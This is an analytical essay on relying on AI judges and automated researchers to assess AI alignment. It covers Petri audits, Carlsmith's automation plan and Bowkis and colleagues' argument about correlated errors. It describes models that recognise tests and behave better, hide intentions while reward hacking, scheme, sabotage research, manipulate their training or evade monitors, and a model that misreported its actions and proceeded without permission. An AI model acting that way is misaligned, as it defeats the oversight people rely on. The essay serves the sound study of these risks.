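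Early auditors either kept pressuring the target until it misbehaved or gave up after one refusal. In tests of whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders, the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that then contacted the authorities may only have been following the auditor's suggestion. Auditors can also include clues that the scenario is a test, such as a file named scheming_test.py. Anthropic found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditor's messages as in real people's, and some scenarios contained dates from before the target's training had ended.

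Some transcripts are ambiguous. In one scenario, the target discovered that its company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents described the water as harmless but also mentioned keeping the matter quiet, and some models still tried to alert outsiders. A judge could call that a misunderstanding, a breach of confidentiality or a sign that the model was playing a part in a story. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, out of a maximum of 1.

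The judge's answer can also depend on what else people ask it to look for. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a reply that told a parent to try melatonin on a ten-year-old for a few weeks and did not suggest seeing a doctor. The judge found a violation when asked only about a rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when asked about the whole rulebook containing that rule. The judges they tested almost always erred in this direction, and more so with longer rulebooks. Petri's developers had noticed a problem that may be related: their judge sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned contrary to its instructions, and giving it extra categories such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to help. More categories may therefore correct a judge that flags too much or make a good one too lenient,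 and researchers can't tell which without reading transcripts themselves.

The way scores are summarized can change how serious the results seem. Suppose 97 conversations score 1 for sabotage and three score 10. The average of 1.27 sounds reassuring, but reporting that the model attempted sabotage three times is equally accurate and more alarming. In its study of whistleblowing, Anthropic counted only conversations that scored 9 or 10, and a lower threshold would have produced higher rates.

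Each of these choices may be defensible and have only a modest effect, but the effects multiply. Suppose a model would deceive people in 10% of the situations it meets. If the seeds leave out a third of those situations, the model recognises the test and behaves honestly in a third of the rest, and the judge misses a third of the remaining lies, the audit will find deception in about 3% of cases. People who rely on the audit will then think the model deceives about a third as often as it does, even though nobody was careless or dishonest.

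Anthropic warns that Petri's scores mean little in absolute terms and recommends using them to compare models. Comparison removes any error that affects both models equally, but if the newer model is better at recognising tests, it will look better aligned than the older one even if it isn't. Anthropic thought this had made some of Sonnet 4.5's scores slightly too good.

### When people reread only a few

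Anthropic advises researchers to check an AI judge by reading a representative sample of transcripts themselves. The usefulness of this check depends on the size of the sample and on how good the researchers are at spotting errors.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 transcripts and misjudges 50 of them (5%). People then reread 20 at random and notice half of the errors they encounter. Each transcript they reread has a 2.5% chance of revealing an error, so there is about a 60% chance (0.975^20) that they find none of the 50 errors.

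| Transcripts reread | Chance of finding nothing if people notice half the errors | Chance of finding nothing if they notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 7% | 60% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 22% |

The first column of results covers unchecked work whose errors people can recognise about half the time. Rereading 100 transcripts instead of 20 would almost certainly reveal some of them. The second column covers work that is closer to uncheckable. If readers notice only a tenth of the errors, they have to reread 100 transcripts to do as well as readers who notice half would do with 20.

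Finding no errors in a sample of 20 transcripts also doesn't rule out a much higher error rate. If the AI had misjudged 28% of the transcripts and reviewers noticed half of its errors, they would still find none about 5% of the time.

Readers may not agree on what counts as an error either. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study in which researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated human ratings of such things as toxicity and chatbot safety. They found that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few to compare models reliably, and that it generally takes more than ten to capture the range of opinion. One busy researcher reading 20 transcripts provides only one rating for each.

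### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

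Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the models worked from internal records such as Slack messages. The public figure for how much Anthropic relies on Claude therefore depends on Claude's own judgment. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. People who did the work could check a sample of the ratings, and they might well disagree about whether Claude was leading or only collaborating.

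The index covers research on making AI more capable as well as alignment research, and it does not measure how closely people supervise. A researcher supervising a task that Claude leads could be reading every line or only glancing at the result.

The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. METR cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Its estimate supports the general picture but does not verify the 26% figure.

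People see little of the agents' work, according to figures published with the index. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system went through the transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

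Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand, which would mean 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would be reading about one in every one or two million, chosen by AI. The 50 transcripts they read cannot show what the monitors miss. To learn that, people would also have to read transcripts the monitors had passed. If one in a thousand of these contained something serious, they would need to read about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one.

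AI systems also review code written by AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer examine every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

### AI judgments in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic based important conclusions about alignment on automated audits. In July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the same kind of audit, partly because Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing to help people misuse it and to believe unverifiable claims of authorisation.

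These claims are about scores, and Anthropic has since said the same of safety claims in general. In a post that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". It recommended validating AI graders against human experts.

People still contribute a lot to the audits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 qualities. So people choose most of what the audit looks for, while AI decides how each scenario unfolds and interprets the result.

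Anthropic has also tested its judges for favouritism by telling them that Claude wrote a transcript and checking whether the score goes up. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A bias that small matters only when the models being compared have very close scores.

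A judge that doesn't favour Claude's name may still share Claude's blind spots, which was also a risk when Claude reviewed Claude's code in the August experiment. Judges from other developers would help, but they have their own biases. In the 2025 trial of Petri, GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, and o4-mini gave more lenient scores to almost every model.

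Anthropic also asks Claude to review the whole alignment assessment. Two of its system cards, one of them from June 2026, include a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Such a review could be useful if Claude points out a gap that people can then confirm, as with Leike's bug-finding assistants, but it is much less useful if Claude finds nothing wrong.

Sometimes people decide that a score can't support a conclusion. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run campaigns to influence people. The model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test was too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as the targets. People could judge what the AI-produced score meant because they knew how the test worked.

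The best validation compares an AI's judgment with a record that no AI wrote. In a study of how people use its coding tool, Anthropic had a model read and classify each session, then compared the labels with automatic logs of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain changes. The label is therefore usually right when the model applies it, but the comparison doesn't show how many coding sessions the model labelled as something else. Judgments about whether a model meant to deceive someone can't be checked this way, because no such log exists for them.

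### Does delegating judgment already require trust?

An AI judge will face cases that its instructions do not settle, no matter how closely people direct it. On one view, people who delegate evaluation are therefore already trusting the AI, so there is no real line between delegation and deference.

On this argument, people can fairly easily delegate testing whether a model's behaviour breaks a stated principle, because they have a standard to compare the answer with. Specifying what counts as breaking the principle is harder to delegate because there is no independent standard for it. A principle such as "don't mislead the user" is too general to cover every case, so whoever applies it has to use discretion, much as an official does when a claimant's circumstances don't fit the rules. If people cannot verify an AI's use of that discretion, they need grounds to trust it, so they should ask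 whether the AI can handle cases the rules leave open, whether it does so predictably, and whether people can correct it when it goes wrong.

Defenders of the distinction between delegating and deferring can reply that people can limit an AI judge's discretion and check a sample of its decisions. They can define each quality narrowly and require a quotation for every finding, as Petri does with its judge. They can then grade 100 of the cases it judged for misleading answers, without seeing its verdicts, and compare the results. If the judge has been too lenient on lies of omission, they can change its instructions and run it again. This would still be delegation, even though the judge used discretion, because people would have caught the mistake.

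The argument's third condition also depends on checking, since people can't correct a mistake that nobody has found. Its comparison with science depends on checking too, because researchers accept many results they have never replicated partly because other people can examine the work and sometimes find that it is wrong. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that this works because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may make the same ones.

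The commenter also points out that research requires judgment throughout. An agent writing code for an experiment decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the program, and double-checking every such decision is impractical. People can instead pick a few projects at random and redo them from the raw data, as long as they make their own choices rather than follow the agent's. They don't need to know where the agent's decisions are to do this.

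A cheaper way to check results is to have AI repeat the work, and Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Models have become good at one version of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in a benchmark of published research in 2024, and had reached the top of the benchmark's scoring range fifteen months later. Repeating an experiment can expose a lucky result, but every repetition that uses a bad measure will have the same flaw.

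The distinction between delegating to an AI judge and deferring to it holds where people can second-guess the judge's decisions. It is harder to maintain where they would have no better idea than the judge. Suppose a new model starts giving its users small, accurate hints that favour one of its own earlier recommendations, and no rule covers this. The judge gives these conversations a 2, so nobody sorting by score ever reads them. A random sample might include one, but ten reviewers might then split evenly over whether it was manipulation or good advice. They can still write a rule for such cases, and the judge will then be applying their standard. If they instead ask the judge to define manipulation, because it seems to understand the subject better than they do, rereading its transcripts will only show them whether it applies its own definition consistently.

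## Carlsmith's proposal to automate testable research first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, Joe Carlsmith argues that people should start by automating the alignment research that experiments can test. They could then use the results to work out how to trust AI with questions that experiments can't settle, such as what ought to count as manipulation.

Carlsmith's milestone is Leike's "minimal viable product", which Carlsmith takes to mean AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Once people had such AI, they could let the research run, keep reviewing it, and step in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point when people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research.

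### What experiments can and cannot test

Carlsmith calls research empirical if experiments can help people tell whether it is right. In one of his examples, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide them but continued to reward hack. Other researchers can check this result by repeating the training on another model and counting how often it reward hacks.

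Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal proofs help much and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. At the time, people mostly had to evaluate the idea by arguing about it. Researchers can now run such debates and count how often the judge picks the right answer, so whether the idea works has become a largely empirical question. The theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but Carlsmith does not call it conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

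Carlsmith thinks people are much better at judging empirical research because experiments keep correcting them. Experts in physics and biology have made clear progress and agree about a lot of it. Progress is harder in fields where experiments are harder to run, such as economics, where researchers often have to rely on existing data. Experiments are unusually easy to run in alignment research, since researchers can look inside a model, change it and run it again at computer speed. Philosophers and political thinkers have also made progress, but they still disagree about far more. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, even though both were honest.

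In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. The commenter had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found two different figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. The commenter believed one team had measured something else and mistaken it for reabsorption time, and expected some empirical alignment papers to contain similar mistakes.

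Carlsmith replied that suspecting such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, but that people can then test the suspicion. The commenter answered that this works only if somebody raises the suspicion, and that a reader can't confirm an AI's claim that a paper is missing nothing. Carlsmith pointed out that companies face the same difficulty when they ask an AI for a better model design, since they don't know what it failed to suggest. That is true, but a company that misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system, which is worse than missing an improvement to a model's design.

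By late 2026, AI had automated only some of this empirical work. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind "number go up", where people only have to check whether a score improved. Both of Anthropic's experiments were of this kind. Most of the research that Carlsmith wants to automate first is more like the two open-ended projects that experts rejected.

### Judging the answer or judging the AI

People can evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by checking the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused and the second process-focused. Most evaluations combine them. For example, a detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this depends on her assumption that the suspect could not have invented such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were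 a superintelligence.

People can judge an AI's output unaided or with scalable oversight. Scalable oversight might involve splitting a long argument into small claims, having AIs debate it, or writing down people's standards and training an AI to apply them. Carlsmith says it is an open question how far these methods can go. He mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do the work.

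Judging the process means using an AI's behavior on tasks people can check to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it will do on level 3. They can also use interpretability to study its motives. In the extreme case, they could see that the AI was trying its hardest to do what they wanted, though it might still be wrong.

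Carlsmith illustrates the difference with the conceptual question of whether an AI that behaves well in every safe test would still behave well if it could take over the world. People can safely test an AI only in situations where it could not take over. He thinks evidence from these tests can help answer the question, because people often make confident predictions about situations they have not seen. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before ever handing him a knife, that Bob won't stab them. The comparison fails, however, if the AI behaves well only because it can't take over.

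Suppose that an AI researcher writes twenty pages concluding that one particular model would go on behaving well.

To judge the output, people read the twenty pages and split the argument into claims, some of which can be tested, such as the claim that the model did not recognise the tests as tests. A second AI argues the opposite case. People still have to decide whether the argument overlooks some important difference between being tested and having real power. The second AI may point one out for them to consider, but if it finds none, they can only think harder about the question themselves.

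To judge the process, people put the twenty pages aside and study the AI that wrote them. They show it how various models behaved in easy tests and ask it to predict what those models will do with more freedom or stronger temptations, in situations researchers can still stage safely. They stage these situations, score the predictions, and gradually make the situations less like the original tests. They also look inside the AI for signs that it favours conclusions its reviewers would like. If it does well, they have a reason to believe what it says about real power, and that reason would be just as good if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

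### From testable research to the rest

Carlsmith uses both approaches in a plan that works roughly as follows.

1. **Automate empirical research.** AIs propose experiments, run them and interpret the results. People judge this work much as they judge other scientists' work, with AI help.
2. **Use it to improve oversight.** The automated researchers invent ways to help people judge difficult work and test them on questions with known answers. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can reproduce the results with the AI's help.
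3. **Use it to understand how AIs generalise.** The researchers test models in a huge variety of situations, look for patterns, and study how different training changes them. They also improve interpretability and ways of detecting scheming.
4. **Automate conceptual research.** People give this work to AIs whose behaviour they now understand better, and judge it with the oversight methods that did best.

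The plan uses AI that nobody has yet trusted with conceptual research to prepare for automating that research, which may seem circular. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that this preparation does not require major conceptual advances that people can't test. He compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which might not require its builders to do much physics themselves. Those builders could check the AI's physics with experiments, but people who build an AI to do conceptual research will have much less to check its work against. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that people can build such an AI than to the claim that they can tell whether it works.

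One LessWrong commenter asked how understanding models better would help people automate a judgment such as whether an untestable idea is a good contribution to alignment. I think it might help people decide whether to believe an AI that calls the idea good, though it would not show them whether the idea is good.

The plan moves from delegation to deference at the fourth step, where people no longer have an experiment that can show the AI's claim is wrong, as they do in the first three. They can still reject an idea if they find a flaw in it, but once they can no longer judge it by thinking about it, they have to rely on the AI's record and what they know of its motives. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that evidence about the process becomes more important as evidence from the output gets weaker "or if it disappears entirely".

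People can end up relying on a track record even when they use methods designed for judging outputs. Someone who sees from a debate why an argument fails has judged the argument. But if she can't follow the debate and accepts the winner because debates usually reached the right answer in step 2, she is relying on the track record of the method, rather than that of one AI.

Another commenter worried that the essay might unintentionally be a "shell game" about which research comes before the automated researcher and which comes after. Carlsmith replied that the analysis wouldn't change much if readers assumed that the automated researcher must be ready for full hand-off, able to make and pursue long-term plans. On that assumption, people would need enough evidence to trust it with conceptual research before it had done much of that research.

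### What a good record can show

Even an AI that isn't scheming could do well on every task people can check and still fail on the ones they can't. According to one commenter, people may be unable to tell whether they are measuring how good an alignment approach is or how good it looks to humans. The two match at levels 1 and 2, where humans judge well, but may differ at level 3. The commenter expected that AIs trained to evaluate alignment research would be more likely to learn what looks good to humans than what is good.

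Suppose people think their AI is equally likely to have learned to be right or to have learned to be convincing. They give it 1,000 questions on which reviewers always recognise a wrong answer, and it gets them all right. An equally able AI of either kind would have done the same, so people have learned nothing about which kind they have.

The reviewers would learn much more from ten questions on which a wrong answer would usually convince them but someone else knows the right one. Suppose an AI that has learned to be right gets 95% of such questions correct, and one that has learned to be convincing gets 60% correct. If the AI being tested gets all ten correct, it is about 99 times as likely to have learned to be right as to have learned to be convincing.

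The value of a record therefore depends on how people know the right answers. Carlsmith suggests several ways to test oversight methods, including on questions like those in conceptual research. Some of these tests are much better than others at exposing answers that only look good.

| Test | How people know the right answer | Could it expose answers that only look good? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists use AI to reproduce string theory results it has not seen | Specialists have already established the results | Yes, if the non-specialists would accept a wrong result |
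| People use AI to find flaws in a philosophical argument | Researchers planted the flaws | Yes, for the kinds of flaw researchers know how to plant |
| AI forecasts events from after its training data ends | The events have happened | Yes |
| AI predicts what a simulated society will do | Researchers run the simulation | Yes, but only for the simulation |
| AI answers narrow philosophical questions | Philosophers largely agree on the answers | Not if the philosophers share a mistake |

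An AI that did well on all of these tests would deserve more trust than one that had only pleased its reviewers. But none of the tests includes the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people. Someone has to decide whether forecasting elections or finding planted flaws is similar enough to that problem for the test results to predict how well the AI would do on it, and this is itself a conceptual question. If people can't answer it and ask the AI instead, they are relying on the judgment they were trying to test.

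Carlsmith himself has doubts about how far oversight can extend. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, trying to judge a new piece of string theory. He thinks they would be in a poor position to do so even if they split the work into many small parts and listened to AIs debate it. Human string theorists might be no better placed to judge superhuman research.

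This also limits what the string theory test in step 2 can show. Physicists from another field already know most of the mathematics and can recognise a physical argument, so their success would not show that the same method works for people who understand far less. Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers only have to match top human experts, whose work other experts are closer to being able to judge. This makes the beginning of the plan more plausible but helps less with the more capable systems that come later.

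### Scheming, time and effort

Studying how AIs generalise helps much less if they are scheming. In 2025, Carlsmith thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming. He found it plausible that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research would not be schemers either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models. Even if they were schemers by default, people might be able to detect and prevent it.

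If that failed too, people could try to get useful research out of schemers while preventing them from doing harm. Carlsmith calls this scary and says that people should first look for another plan, such as slowing down AI development. This approach would depend heavily on checking the output, so he is more optimistic about using it for empirical research than for conceptual research. Even a perfect check would not reveal good ideas that the AI had withheld.

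Scientists have rarely had to look for sabotage, so science's good record doesn't settle whether such checks would catch it. Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could have deliberately led physics astray while other physicists were watching for this, and he expects intuitions to differ. He thinks experiments and formal methods would at least make such sabotage harder.

Carlsmith worries more directly about practical problems. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. Developers might not do the tedious work of adapting AI to alignment research, or might not give the research enough computing power and staff. They might also run out of time if AI began to improve very quickly. Carlsmith says simply that people have to do the work and make the time. He adds that slowing capabilities research would remain extremely important even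 after they had automated alignment research.

Companies might solve some of the evaluation problems for commercial reasons. They also want AI to do biology, design products and plan business strategy, and people find much of that work hard to judge. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, though he warns that the solutions may come too late and that mistakes in alignment could do much more harm than mistakes in those other areas.

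One LessWrong commenter thought that even this was too optimistic, because companies can often wait and see what happens. Someone who can't judge a business plan could still give an AI $100,000, tell it to make a billion, and reward it a year after withdrawing the money if nobody had found any wrongdoing. The same method can't train an AI never to take over, because nobody could withhold the reward after a takeover. Companies could therefore automate much of the economy without learning how to evaluate work whose failures would be too dangerous to wait for.

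Another commenter raised the related concern that capabilities research, which companies can ultimately judge by revenue, may be easier to automate than alignment research. If so, extra work on automating alignment might not close the gap. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said that laws and norms would probably have to play an important role in slowing development.

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, but could plausibly fail because of poor evaluation, scheming or a lack of resources. He finds the alternatives no more comforting. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or powerful AI might take a long time to arrive, but he would not count on either. Countries could agree to a long global pause, or people could use AI to develop whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and have the emulated people do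 the research. He therefore thinks people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work.

In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues examined a plan much like Carlsmith's and argued that it could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment of whether an AI is safe, even if no AI is scheming.

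## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about the overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the overall safety assessment, in which a developer uses all the evidence to estimate how likely a new system is to be scheming. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that if a developer puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred systems, about one of them is scheming.

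Developers already make such assessments in several forms. One is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. Anthropic's Risk Reports are another form. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they aim to give a candid picture of the overall risk every three to six months, and Anthropic will work towards having outsiders review them. An overall safety assessment can also be the judgment of one person or one AI. Bowkis and colleagues think it can even be implicit in a survey of research staff.

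### How each agent helps to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last.

1. People establish that the first one, Agent 0, is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment of it.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then joins the researchers assessing Agent 2.
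4. The cycle repeats, with Agent N helping to assess Agent N+1, and people hand over more of the research each time.

The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that its assessors are always able to align it. But if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, people also need to know whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Even a harmless agent could stop the process if nobody can tell whether its research is any good.

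Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the alignment research could contain serious errors that no one notices, leading people to believe wrongly that the plan has succeeded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could have been scheming all along and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

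A small risk at each step adds up. Suppose, as an illustration, that each assessment has an independent 5% chance of passing an agent that is scheming. The chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about 40%. The first time it happens, a schemer joins the assessors, so an honest mistake can lead to the sabotage that Bowkis and colleagues set aside.

### Two judgments that are hard to check

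The first judgment is whether a measurement is informative about alignment. Developers can test a model's programming ability by giving it programming problems, then adjust the training based on the results. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it a chance to do serious harm, so they measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that look for signs of deception inside a model. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the behaviour that matters.

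The second difficult task is combining the evidence. This would be simple arithmetic if the studies were independent, but they share methods and assumptions, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add a third task, steering the research, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the studies cover enough ground.

In the early stages of automation, as in Anthropic's April experiment, people still make most of these judgments themselves. They aren't deferring to the agents, but they still have nothing to show them when their judgment is wrong. Later, the agents invent the measures and assemble the assessments, perhaps using concepts that people don't recognise. The human researchers then resemble a funding body reading the reports from its grants. If they accept an assessment whose central judgments they can't evaluate, they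 are deferring to the agents, even if they have checked the code and data behind every study.

### Ten studies with one assumption

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, Agent N writes ten papers, each providing evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide much weaker evidence than they seem to.

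An example with invented numbers makes the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose a safe model passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and a scheming model with probability 0.3. Before the studies, people consider the model equally likely to be safe or scheming, and it then passes all ten.

A safe model is three times as likely as a scheming one to pass any one study. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by 3^10, or 59,049, and the chance that it is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.002%.

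Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and if so, a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. The calculation becomes:

P(ten passes if safe) = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

P(ten passes if scheming) = (0.9 × 0.3^10) + (0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 0.035

P(scheming after ten passes) = 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.349) ≈ 9%

The 0.9 at the start of the second line is the chance that the assumption is true. The remaining risk is more than 5,000 times what people would calculate if they treated the studies as independent.

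| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 20 | under 0.000001% | 9.1% |

After about five studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One more study that does not depend on the assumption would reduce it from 9% to about 3%. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the remaining risk would be about 1%. So a developer with plenty of AI labour should test the assumption, or find evidence that doesn't need it, before running another hundred studies that rely on it.

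That advice helps only people who know what the assumption is. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others come from the agents, which may have learned the same bias from the same training, or from human reviewers who share a blind spot.

Checking the studies two at a time might not reveal the connection either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are correlated. In an artificial example, studies A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of each other, and study C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of these studies are independent, so someone who checked only the pairs would estimate a one in eight chance that all three are wrong, but the actual chance is one in four.

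The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If Agent N+1 learns to do it, all of those papers fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian belief network, a tool safety engineers use, might help with part of this problem. The network is a diagram of uncertain claims in which arrows show how the probability of one depends on another. It could easily handle the ten studies above, but it couldn't account for an assumption that nobody had thought to put in the diagram.

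### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers are also bad at both kinds of judgment, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that errors in AI research will be harder to find.

Optimisation pressure seems the hardest to avoid. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a thousand papers, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training cuts those 80 to 4 and has no effect on the other 20. The agent now makes 24 errors, about a quarter as many as before. But reviewers find 4 errors instead of 80, so they will think the agent is twenty times as reliable, while missing 20 of the 24 errors that remain.

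Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't make, such as the revealing file name in the first section. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from its style, which a human reviewer would have no reason to check. People can easily correct many of these mistakes once they know about them, so this reason is less worrying than the first, at least for mistakes that occur often.

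Copies of one agent, like those in Anthropic's August experiment, share weights and training, so their errors are also correlated. Agents that learned from the same reward model, a system that scores their answers during training, will inherit its biases.

The amount of research makes this harder. Ten papers contain 45 pairs that might share an assumption. The 1,601 short papers from Anthropic's August experiment contain almost 1.3 million, and larger groups can share assumptions too.

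The last reason applies mainly to AI much more capable than people. A method of aligning such a system might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. People could not then find an error in the argument, however long they spent on it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow once agents design their own measures of alignment, because a hidden flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it.

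### Why people can't wait for errors to surface

Science survives a lot of bad judgment because later results expose it. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually forced physicists to abandon the aether, and its long popularity did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment, and that researchers might be unable to tell which.

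The more serious difficulty is that people may discover a safety assessment was mistaken when they deploy a misaligned AI. If the AI is powerful enough, they may not get the chance to revise their theory.

A fair objection is that developers are still learning from their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that current models are often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the reasons compelling. The assessment worked in this case, but it did so by finding problems. If a model passed every test, people would still have to make the two hard judgments.

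David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 partly because he thought the time for trial and error was over. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his view that releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He reached a conclusion similar to that of Bowkis and colleagues, though he was not responding to them, while working at a company that had relied on fixing problems after release.

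### Two ways to train a better judge

If people can't wait for errors to appear, they need agents that make these judgments well the first time. Simply rewarding the answers that people like won't produce such agents, because people's own judgment is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives and think both have unsolved problems.

One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over to the harder one. For example, people may want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for which they have the answers. An agent that gets good at this may have learned a great deal about what makes models honest, or it may have learned only how models behave on those tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, the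 training won't correct that.

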